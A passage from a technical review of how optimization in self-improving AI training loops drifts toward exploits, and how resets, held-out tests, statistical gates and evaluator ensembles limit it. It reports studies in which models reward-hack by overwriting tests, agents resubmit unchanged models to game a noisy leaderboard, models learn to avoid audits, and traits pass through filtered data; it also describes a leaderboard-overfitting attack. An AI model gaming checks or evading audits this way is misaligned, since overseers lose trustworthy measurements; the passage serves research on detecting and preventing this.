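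| Halfway between base model and last policy | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2 |

Interpolating with the previous starting point only slows the drift, because that point has itself drifted, whereas averaging with the base model every time limits the drift. Elastic Reset is closer to the bottom row, since it brings the base model back into the average at every reset. The table shows only why it matters which models are averaged, because real training doesn't move in a straight line and a small change in weights can produce a large change in behavior.

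### Retraining the base model on selected data

Early self-training methods often used full resets. In STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, and the software fine-tunes the original model on the solutions that reach the right answer. The improved model writes the next batch of solutions, but fine-tuning starts again from the original. ReST-EM, from Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also retrains the base model in each round. According to Wolf and colleagues, the first group to use iterated RLHF, in 2022, did the same.

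More recent work often carries the weights forward, as the *Scaling Up RL* runs did. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a loop in which a model generates a batch of answers, trains on them in proportion to their reward, and continues from the resulting weights. The paper proves that when the model chooses from a fixed list of actions, this loop converges on the action with the highest average reward, even if that action is an exploit.

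Resetting the weights may not prevent this, because the training data can preserve the effects of selection. Suppose 1% of a base model's solutions use an exploit that always passes the check, while honest attempts pass one time in five. About 4.8% of the accepted solutions then contain the exploit. A base model that learns to imitate them will use the exploit in 4.8% of its attempts at new problems. If honest attempts still pass one time in five, the exploit's share of accepted solutions rises to 20% in the second round and 56% in the third.

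Discarding the weights after each round doesn't change these figures, because each new model learns its habits from the previous model's accepted answers. If every batch came from the base model instead, the share would stay at 4.8%, but useful skills would also stop accumulating.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. In its loop, a model generates K candidates, a person or reward model picks one (usually a high-scoring one), and the next model trains on the picks. When K is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r(x)), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A round of RLHF with a moving anchor and β = 1 makes the same update, so selection builds up in the same way in both loops, even though the curation loop has no anchor.

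The formula has no term for the weights at the start of a round. It assumes that each model fits its training data perfectly, so a model retrained from the base would end up identical to one that continued from the last round. Real fine-tuning is usually too short to fit the data perfectly, so a reset should still keep the model somewhat closer to the base than continuing would.

Ferbach and colleagues also tested the loop on a model that generates small pictures of ten kinds of object. In each round the model produced 50,000 images, and a selection step kept 2,500 for retraining, favoring those that an image classifier was confident about. The classifier was more confident about some kinds of object than others, so the mix became more and more uneven, although nobody had chosen to favor any kind.

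Mixing in original data reduced this effect. If the next model trains on one part original data to λ parts selected data, and λ is below 1/(K − 1), the divergence from the original model never exceeds

−ln(1 − λ(K − 1))

With four candidates per choice and λ = 0.2, one-sixth of the training data comes from selection, and the limit is 0.92 nats for any number of rounds. By the same reasoning, no output can become more than 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)) times as likely as it was originally, which is 2.5 times in this example. An exploit that began at 1% would therefore never exceed 2.5%, and the same limit would apply to a useful behavior.

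### Filtering out the exploits first

A developer who suspects an exploit could remove every example of it before retraining the base model. This helps less than one might expect.

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini solve coding problems with a prompt that encouraged cheating on the tests. They kept only the honest solutions and fine-tuned models on them without the prompt. GPT-4o cheated more often after this training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already cheated a lot, cheated less often. But every model cheated more than it did after ordinary fine-tuning, which left the prompt in.

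The filter had checked the solutions but not the model's reasoning, which was also in the data. Half of the reasoning samples mentioned test cases, and about a third included an intention to pass them. Fine-tuning taught the models to think about the tests even though none of the examples ended in cheating. The final dataset had only 146 examples, which made it possible to check many by hand but leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

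A policy that has learned to cheat over several rounds is much like the prompted model. Its honest answers may still contain reasoning that makes cheating more likely, and a freshly reset model would learn from that reasoning.

The definition of an exploit can also be too narrow. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a sample counted as reward hacking only if the model overwrote the tests without also writing a full correct solution. A monitor with access to the correct labels removed every such sample from training, but reward hacking still developed in four of ten runs. The training data still included correct solutions that also overwrote the tests, as well as unsuccessful attempts to cheat, so training kept reinforcing the habit of overwriting tests. These runs did not use resets, but a reset model trained on the same samples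 would be learning from examples of the same habit.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Some data can pass a trait from one model to another without any visible sign of it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model, given a prompt saying that it loves cats, continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes everything except numbers and separators. A "student" model fine-tuned on the lists, without the prompt, becomes more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal.

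In the original experiments, this happened only when teacher and student shared a base model. Cloud and colleagues argue that because the two start from the same weights, imitating any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction similar to the change in the teacher's weights.

A policy reset creates this condition because the last round's policy is the teacher and the base model it came from is the student.

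Later studies disagree about how strict the condition is. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between small models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and architectures, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student shared the same Pythia base model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. With different initial weights and a different order of training data, the share was 19% and the median increase was 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. The student named the cat 2.0% of the time before training and 1.2% after.

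Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the settings of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, did get transfer when training all the weights of a small model.

How often the trait appeared also depended on the prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The fine-tuned model named the wolf in 50% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. The rate before training was 9%. A developer could therefore test a reset model under one prompt, find no sign of the trait, and still see it under another.

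A preference for a particular animal is very different from an exploit, and none of these experiments retrained a base model on the filtered output of a policy that had learned to cheat. But they do show that inspecting training data can't rule out traces of earlier selection. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a possible remedy from earlier work, which is to mask the few positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Most of the transfer depends on these positions, and masking them mostly removes it, but finding them requires knowing which trait to look for.

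### Evaluators that earlier rounds have shaped

In some loops, the model judges its own answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simple version in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model assigns to it. In each round, the KL term penalizes divergence from the previous round's policy.

Suppose the base model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. With a KL penalty of β = 1 and training to the optimum, each round squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The table compares this with two kinds of reset that both restore the weights and the anchor.

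| What the loop does | A after round 1 | A after round 2 | A after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries everything over | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| Resets the policy, but the last policy is the judge | 69% | 77% | 84% |
| Resets the policy and uses the base model as the judge | 69% | 69% | 69% |

When the last policy is the judge, the loop still becomes more confident each round, but more slowly. Stopping the accumulation requires resetting the judge too.

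Fu and colleagues prove that the effect of an unconfident base model fades exponentially with the number of rounds, and they give this as the reason self-rewarding works. This helps if the base model's preferred answer is usually right, but when that answer is wrong, the model's confidence in it approaches certainty just as quickly.

A fixed evaluator can also cause problems. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025), one model wrote search problems, another solved them, and a third graded the solutions. The problem writer and solver both improved in the early rounds. But when the grader received no further training, the writer began to increase its reward by exploiting the grader's uncertainty. Resetting the writer would have removed this learned behavior but not the flaw in the grader, which the next writer could learn to exploit too.

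### Resets that keep the winners

Researchers who build program loops also use the word "reset", sometimes for a procedure that increases selection. FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, evolves programs in separate groups called islands, which all begin with the same program. Every four hours, the software deletes all the programs on the worse half of the islands and restarts each of those islands with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*).

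Reseeding an island with the best program from a randomly chosen island in the better half replaces populations that have stopped improving, but it doesn't remove accumulated optimization. The new island starts with a program that has already been through many rounds of selection. Choosing at random from the better half of the islands adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of optimization, and choosing the best program on that island adds more. A reset to the base would restart the islands with the original program.

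It was reasonable for FunSearch to keep its best programs. One of its tasks was the cap set problem, finding the largest set of points in a grid with no three in a line. A computer can check any proposed set exactly, so more selection produces larger valid sets rather than exploits. In eight dimensions, the search found a set of 512 points, larger than any previously known, but only 4 of 140 experiments reached it. Restarting from the original program every four hours would probably have made that result even less likely.

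The same procedure would be risky with the transaction scheduler that skipped most of its work. The program with the exploit had the highest score, so its island would have survived every reset and supplied the starting program for other islands.

### What to clear, and what it costs

A reset reduces accumulated optimization only if it clears everything that the evaluator's past choices have shaped. In a loop that trains weights, this includes the earlier policies' answers that the evaluator accepted and any judge trained on them. In a loop that evolves programs, it includes the archive and the model's notes. If a developer restores the starting program but leaves a note recommending the last winner's main trick, the model can rebuild that winner in one step.

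Clearing the context can be enough when the problem lies there, as it did for the essay judge that shared the author's history.

Developers can safely keep more across resets when they have independent labels. Wolf and colleagues kept every answer from earlier policies and benefited, because the gold model had labeled each one. Keeping the same answers with only the proxy's scores would have preserved the proxy's mistakes. The equivalent in a program loop is to check what old winning programs really do, then keep them as test cases for the evaluator rather than as parents for new programs.

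Resets give up more improvement on tasks that depend more on accumulated optimization. In Yang and Shi's experiment with bank customers' questions, returning to the first prompt at every step lost most of the achievable improvement. On most of the tasks that Oved and colleagues studied, frequent resets would have lost little.

Less frequent resets are a compromise. If the loop of thirty generations returns to the starting program after every tenth generation and the developer keeps the best of the three resulting programs, the maximum accumulated optimization falls from 36 nats to about 12.5. Improvements and exploits that need fifteen successive edits both become much harder to find.

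Resets give no protection against an exploit that takes only one edit, because the loop still tries 240 candidates. They also can't help when a single round does the damage, as it did for the Gemma model trained on mathematics problems. A reset after that round would remove the bad policy, but the next round would start from the same base model and use the same judge.

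## Evaluators held out from selection

A held-out evaluator only measures the loop's results, whereas generation limits, KL budgets and resets restrict the loop itself.

An evaluator stays held out only if its score influences no choice, whether by people or software, during the search or after it. Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to check winners on held-out data after the experiment, and to keep the scoring code in a separate file that the model can't see.

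### How a test becomes part of the loop

A test can start out held out and lose that status without anyone noticing. Each of these uses makes it part of the evaluator:

- A team runs its ten best programs on the held-out test and reports the one with the highest score.
- A team watches the held-out score during the run and stops when it looks good.
- A team uses held-out results to choose settings for the next run, such as the wording of the prompt.
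- A program fails the test, so the team changes something and tests again until a program passes.

Using held-out scores to decide when to stop a run can bias the final score, even though this use looks the most harmless. Suppose every candidate in a run truly answers 50% of questions correctly, the test has 200 questions, and the team stops at the first score of 55% or more. Each candidate has about a 9% chance of scoring that high by luck. Over thirty candidates with independent errors, the chance that at least one does is about 94%. A team that stops a run when held-out results get worse has the same problem, and needs another unused test to measure the final candidate.

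A held-out test is useful only if its result can affect a decision, so it has to be acceptable to use it once, for a single decision about a single candidate, with the pass mark fixed beforehand. The chance of passing by luck is then known in advance, but it is no longer known if the team makes a second attempt.

### The best of 150 equal methods

Picking the highest scorer inflates its score even if nobody has cheated and the test is fair. Suppose a loop produces 150 methods, each with a true success rate of 50%, and a team scores them on a 200-item test. Chance alone spreads the scores around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 150 independent draws from a bell curve lies about 2.65 standard deviations above the average, so the top scorer would get about 59% on this test and about 50% on a new one.

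| Test items | Best of 10 | Best of 150 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 55.4% | 59.4% | 61.5% |
| 2,000 | 51.7% | 53.0% | 53.6% |
| 20,000 | 50.5% | 50.9% | 51.1% |

A larger test reduces the bias much more than a shorter list of candidates does. The bias is also smaller when the methods resemble one another, because they tend to get the same items right and their scores vary less. If the methods differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real, but its score is still too high on average.

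### When earlier scores shape later candidates

In this example, the methods existed before anyone read their scores. In a loop, earlier scores influence later candidates, and this adaptive use of the test can do far more damage.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used pure noise to show that selecting on a holdout set can inflate the scores measured on it. They generated 20,000 data points with 10,000 random variables each and labeled every point at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used half of the points for training and half as the holdout set. A simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the holdout set.

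On a test of 10,000 items, the best of 150 useless classifiers would score only about 51%. This classifier scored higher because it combined 500 variables that had passed the check by coincidence, each of which would predict only about 50.6% of the holdout labels on its own.

Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) describes an even simpler attack on machine-learning competition leaderboards. A contestant submits random answers, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and then submits the majority answer among them for each item. On a 200-item yes-or-no test, this attack would score about 69% after 150 random submissions, ten points more than the best single submission. An evolutionary loop could do something similar by accident if it merged programs that had each scored well by luck.

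### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Both papers propose a way to reuse a test without losing its accuracy. In each, an algorithm between the test and its users limits how much the users learn from each score.

Dwork and colleagues call theirs Thresholdout. For each candidate, it does the following:

- It compares the candidate's average score on the training data with its average on the holdout set.
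- If the two differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, it returns the training score. The user learns only that the two roughly agree.
- If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
- When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the experiment with random labels, a threshold of 4 points prevented the overfitting. The method's theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true value until the budget runs out. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the test, as long as the number of overfitted candidates grows more slowly than the square of that size. The method therefore suits a careful analyst better than a loop under strong selection, which may overfit often and exhaust the budget early.

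Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a simpler method that reports a new score only if the candidate beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best score. It rounds each new score to a multiple of that margin. With a margin of 5 points, the reported score can change only about twenty times, however many candidates the loop submits, so the loop gains little information about the test items.

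The Ladder guarantees the accuracy of the best score so far but gives no estimate for the other candidates. With k submissions and n test items, its error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). An ordinary leaderboard's error can grow as √(k/n), as the majority-vote attack shows. Blum and Hardt ran that attack on 4,000 labels, and a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin showed only a small bias. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition through the Ladder, and the rankings barely changed. That competition had little overfitting to begin with, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder does not distort rankings.

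The table applies the constants in the proofs to a test whose estimate must be within 10 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. For the Ladder, the margin is 5 of those 10 points.

| How the test is used | Items for 150 queries | Items for 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates exist before anyone sees a score | 435 | 665 |
| New items for every query | 65,000 | 10 million |
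| Ladder | 42,000 | 62,000 |
| Thresholdout with a budget of 10 | 14 million | 22 million |

By the same reasoning, a 200-item test can be read only once at this accuracy. These are worst-case figures, and real tests usually do much better. Dwork and colleagues' experiment worked with far looser settings than the proof requires. The comparison between rows is still useful. For 150 queries, the Ladder needs about a hundred times as many items as a fixed list of candidates, and only a third fewer than writing new items for every query. It becomes valuable when the number of queries is very large, as it often is in an automated loop.

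Running several agents in parallel weakens the protection if each has its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the required number of items grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so five agents would need about five times as many. Sharing one Ladder among all the agents avoids this.

A test accessed through either algorithm is no longer strictly held out, because its results can influence the search. The algorithms limit how much this reduces the test's accuracy. Their guarantees cover only the score a candidate would get on an unlimited supply of similar items, so they don't correct errors in the scoring itself.

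### One error allowance for a whole run

A loop can also use a second test as a gate, accepting a change only if the test confirms an improvement. If the test wrongly passes 5% of useless changes, a run that tries forty of them has an 87% chance of accepting at least one.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set one error allowance for the entire run. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite would help. The statistical version replaces the proof with a test on newly drawn data. If the total allowance is δ, the test numbered k may wrongly accept a change with probability at most

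δ / (k(k + 1))

With δ at 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These shares never add up to more than 5%, however long the loop runs, so the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%. Every test uses up its share, even if the change is rejected. If only accepted changes counted, a loop could keep testing useless changes at the same threshold until one passed by chance.

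The guarantee holds only if the software freezes the candidate before drawing the test data and the loop can't modify the evaluator, the test data or the record of the remaining allowance.

Wu and colleagues tried the method on a small numerical integration problem where they knew the true quality of every setting. Of 2,000 runs that accepted changes after a quick check on eight samples, 76.5% accepted at least one that didn't help. With the statistical gate, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the gate needed about nine times as many evaluations. On a stricter version of the problem, the quick check made no mistakes either, so the gate only added evaluations.

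Most of the benefit came from testing on more data rather than from the shared allowance. A gate that used a fixed 5% error rate for every test also made no mistakes on the first problem, and it used slightly fewer resources. In simulations with noisier results, the shared allowance reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But nearly all the changes it kept out were neutral rather than harmful, and it rejected more real improvements.

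Those rejections become more common as the run goes on, because each test is stricter than the last. In one calculation, a test detected a modest real gain 29% of the time at the 5% level, but less than 5% of the time at the level set for the tenth test. More data can compensate. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 51,000 samples are enough to confirm a 2-point gain with 80% probability on the first test, and about 82,000 on the tenth.

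The demonstration on an image classifier used one set of images to pick the candidate, a second to decide whether to accept it, and a third only to measure the outcome at the end. The first candidate gained 11.7 points on the first set and 11.9 on the second, and was accepted. The next gained 0.4 points on the first set and nothing on the second, so the software kept the existing model. On the third set, which was the only held-out evaluator, accuracy had risen from 65.4% to 77.4%.

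The gate can't detect an exploit that works on every sample, as skipping transactions did for the scheduler. Wu and colleagues say that their method can't repair a wrong objective.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on the same gate in a system that fixes software bugs. The model writes its own tests from the bug report, and the system uses a test only if the unfixed code fails it. These tests guide the search, and the benchmark's official tests measure only the final result. In single runs, the complete set of mechanisms raised the number of solved problems from 24 to 28 out of 52 with one base model and from 29 to 34 with another. However, these runs left out the statistical gate because it was too slow.

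### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic released a much larger experiment with a hidden benchmark. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small language models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

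For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. A shared leaderboard and forum let the agents build on one another's code. They tried at least 150 methods for nine of the failures and 44 for the tenth.

A method's result on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score. The overall score was the geometric mean of these results. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks would get 40%, compared with 57% for an ordinary average. A method that failed to improve any one of them would get zero. This makes it harder to win by exploiting a single benchmark.

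The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of about 150 noisy scores is biased upward. Their benchmarks averaged about 200 items, as in the example above, though combining several of them reduces the noise.

Some agents tried to exploit that noise. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard.

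The agents never saw any test items, and each failure had a hidden benchmark whose identity they didn't know. A separate user account kept them from accessing the hidden benchmark's data. The top method on the leaderboard beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. If the methods had made no difference there, this would happen about once in a thousand times. However, beating the original model is a weak test and doesn't show how much of the measured gain was real.

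Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to decide which method to test further. They took the leading methods for each failure and picked the one with the highest hidden score. With three equally good finalists and a 200-item test, this choice alone would inflate the winner's hidden score by about 3 points. As Chen and colleagues point out, the hidden benchmark was a validation set from then on. The earlier ten-out-of-ten result still stands, because it concerns the leaderboard's own top method.

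The remaining test held out from selection was Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior in another. A judge rates the worst behavior in each conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The selected methods scored better than the original models on almost every type of failure and conversation length.

Petri also gave some evidence about overoptimization. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard:

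| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came in the lower half of the leaderboard. On deception, the winner was no safer than a middling method. The benchmarks may have stopped being valid for the later methods, or the small models may have been close to the safest behavior they could learn. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell which explanation is right.

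In their larger runs, Chen and colleagues used Petri as the score to optimize. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, closed 65% of the gap for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the released model. Because these scores were used for selection, they are weaker evidence than the Petri results for the small models.

### Shared blind spots

The main objection to held-out evaluators is that they may make the same mistakes as the evaluator in the loop. How serious this is depends on what is held out.

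New items of the same kind test whether a result depends on the particular items in the first test. They expose lucky scores and memorized answers. A different kind of measurement can also expose errors in the scoring.

| Problem | New items, same scoring | Different kind of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| A lucky score | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| A compiler that looks up stored answers | Exposes it | Exposes it |
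| A scheduler that skips most transactions | Misses it | Exposes it if someone counts completed transactions |
| Essays that please the judge but not people | Misses it | Exposes it if people grade them |

Chen and colleagues' hidden benchmarks lie between these two types. Each had to test the same underlying behavior as the visible benchmarks but use different material. For power seeking, the hidden tests used new games from one of the visible benchmarks. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, they used a new format in which the model uses software tools.

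One of their side experiments shows how such a benchmark can fail. They ran a team of agents on prompt injection with only one visible benchmark, and the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The method closed −11.9% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark, making the model slightly worse, and 2.0% on a third, where it hardly changed the model. But it closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the hidden benchmark for prompt injection, so a developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would have concluded that the method worked in general.

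The team repeated the experiment on jailbreaks, with three groups of agents that each optimized a different benchmark. All three groups raised their scores on their own benchmark, but the average change on the others was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. On two of the benchmarks, methods could also score much higher by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, but a separate check on harmless requests caught these methods.

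The same weakness appeared when Petri became the objective. In a run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the submission with the highest safety score also refused harmless requests more often than the original model did, and the software rejected it. Of the 73 submissions rejected in that run, 69 had this fault, and selecting on Petri's safety score alone would have favored them.

Petri shares no scenarios or format with the benchmarks, which makes it the most independent test in the study. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and judged the audits, and another Claude model devised the training methods, so the audits could miss any faults that both models overlook. Anthropic describes such audits as only proxies for misbehavior in real use.

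Choosing a very different measurement also has a drawback, because its results are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues note that a model that lies under pressure may need a different fix from one that lies when told to. A method that fixes only the first problem would fail a test of the second even if it had not exploited the evaluator. Several held-out tests that differ from the evaluator to varying degrees are therefore more informative than one. If a candidate does well on new items but badly on every other kind of test, the problem is probably in the scoring.

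### Detection without prevention

A held-out evaluator can detect overoptimization but does not prevent it, because the loop produces the same candidates whether or not anyone runs the test. In SpecBench, the gaps between visible and hidden scores grew while the hidden tests were in place.

Detection also depends on the size of the test. A score from 200 items has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, so a real decline of 5 points can easily go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues' check for lost abilities had this problem. All ten methods they reported lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. All ten still passed, because the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

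When a final candidate fails the held-out test, the developer may look for a replacement among earlier generations. Scoring thirty earlier candidates on the same test and keeping the best would apply up to 2.4 nats of selection to that test, and the chosen candidate's score would be too high. The developer would then need another unused test to evaluate that candidate, so it makes sense to set aside more than one before the run begins.

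## Rotated and retrained evaluators

A held-out evaluator can reveal an exploit, but the loop keeps selecting on the same flawed score. Developers can also change the evaluator that does the selecting. There are four main ways to do this:

- Several fixed evaluators take turns at deciding selection.
- Every evaluator scores every candidate, and a candidate has to pass them all.
- The developer patches the evaluator whenever someone finds an exploit.
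- The developer retrains the evaluator on newly labeled examples of the loop's latest candidates.

Rotating evaluators, or requiring a candidate to pass all of them, makes it harder for the loop to leave the range where scores are valid, because an exploit has to work on more than one evaluator. Neither method widens that range, since neither makes any evaluator more accurate. Patching an evaluator widens it slightly by correcting the score for one exploit. Retraining can widen it to cover the kinds of candidates the loop now produces, provided the new labels reflect the true objective.

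### Three evaluators and one exploit

Suppose evaluators A, B and C each give an ordinary program 50 points. An exploit raises the score by g points on A's turn and lowers it by c points on each of B's and C's turns. This changes the average score by (g − 2c)/3, so selection on the average favors the exploit only if g exceeds 2c. The table uses g = 6 and c = 4.

| How the loop scores programs | Ordinary program | Program with the exploit |
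|---|---|---|
| A's turn | 50 | 56 |
| B's or C's turn, all programs rescored | 50 | 46 |
| B's or C's turn, old scores kept | 50 | 56 |
| Average of all three | 50 | 49.3 |
| Lowest of the three | 50 | 46 |

Many loops that evolve programs score each program once and store the result. If such a loop rotates its evaluators, the exploit enters the archive on evaluator A's turn with 56 points and stays at the top, because B and C never score it. Its children do badly on B's turn, but the loop keeps choosing the same parent. An honest program would have to gain more than 6 points to displace it. The developer therefore has to rescore the archive each time the evaluator changes.

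Even then, the exploit ranks first again on A's next turn if it is still in the archive. A run that ended on A's turn would select it as the winner, so the final choice should use all three scores.

A loop that trains weights has no stored scores, but the order of turns still matters. With a moving anchor and full training in each round, each turn multiplies the odds of the exploit by e^(x/β), where x is the exploit's gain or loss on that turn. Three turns multiply the odds by e^((g − 2c)/β), so the exploit again grows only if g exceeds 2c. With β = 0.5, g = 1 and c = 0.6, an exploit that starts in 1% of answers rises to 6.9% after A's turn, then falls to 0.67% after B's and C's.

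Averaging works only if the other evaluators penalize the exploit. If their scores don't change, c is zero and any gain from A lets the exploit spread. Using the lowest score is stricter, because B's and C's scores would stay at 50. But one evaluator that underrates a good program can then block it. Anthropic's automated researchers worked under a milder version of this rule, in which they scored zero if they failed to improve on any one of several benchmarks.

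None of these rules helps with an exploit that all three evaluators share. If it gains 6 points from each, it scores 56 in every row of the table.

### Reward models with the same errors

Two teams studied how often evaluators share exploits in 2023, using ensembles, which are groups of reward models that score each answer together. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same preference data with different random seeds, then picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, which is about 8.4 nats of optimization. Compared with a single reward model, the ensemble improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the noisy labels, selecting on the average score still led to overoptimization, but selecting on the lowest score did not.

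Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Using the lowest score reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably worsened the results.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences instead of a gold model's labels and was less optimistic. The researchers pretrained five language models so that the reward models built on them would differ more. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used best-of-n sampling and had a larger reward model compare the selected summaries with the original model's. With a single reward model, the selected summaries won 85.3% of the time. An ensemble that shared one pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and one with separately pretrained models to 90%.

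Some exploits worked on every member of the ensemble. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data for a chat assistant were lists, and people did not favor them. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, and models trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models give different scores to borderline cases similar to their training data, but can all make the same error on answers far from it.

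Adding more judges does little about such errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J judges whose errors vary equally and have an average correlation of ρ. Averaging their scores reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging this many independent judges would:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two.

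Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores look exactly as they would if long answers were better. Detecting the error requires an outside measure of quality, preferably two of different kinds, because random error in a single outside measure looks like an error that all the judges share.

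### Which exploits two reward models share

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. Both learned from the same pool of preference data and were equally accurate on new examples. The researchers trained language models against each reward model separately, then asked them about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things.

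Models trained against the Qwen-based reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of their answers. Those trained against the Llama-based reward model invented details in 17% to 30%, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

Combining the two reward models would not necessarily have stopped the invented details. When Wang and colleagues scored answers from before this training, the Qwen-based reward model gave clearly higher scores to invented details than to honest uncertainty. The Llama-based one favored neither in the answers it scored from the Qwen language model. This is the case where c is zero, so the average of the two scores would still have favored invented details.

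Both reward models also scored answers that agreed with a user's mistake about the same as answers that didn't. Training therefore did not make this sycophancy more common, but alternating between the two models would not have reduced it either.

Wang and colleagues also tested a form of random rotation, in which a better evaluator sometimes replaced the usual one. For a random share of answers, training used the average score of two larger reward models, minus a penalty if the usual, smaller model had scored the answer far too high. Frequent audits of this kind with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20%, while reducing the penalty in proportion, increased the trained model's win rate by about 4 percentage points.

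Auditing the most suspicious answers was no more efficient than auditing at random. Unlike random audits, targeted audits also have a threshold, and a small excess of answers just below it was an early sign that models were learning to avoid being audited.

*AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training AI agents, randomizes the judge's prompt instead, so a policy can't adapt to one fixed wording. This should help against exploits that depend on the prompt, but not against errors in the judge's underlying model.

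### Patching loopholes during optimization

When developers revise an evaluator in response to what a loop finds, the evaluator and the candidates adapt to each other. Wahi calls this co-adaptation and warns that repairing an evaluator can change the problem being optimized.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested patching in 72 simulated systems of rules. They based 32 of these on real regulations, such as those for drug patents and airline tickets, but removed the amendments that had later closed known loopholes. In each round, a language model wrote plans for scoring well under the rules. A second model predicted each plan's outcome and scored it, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the first model on the results.

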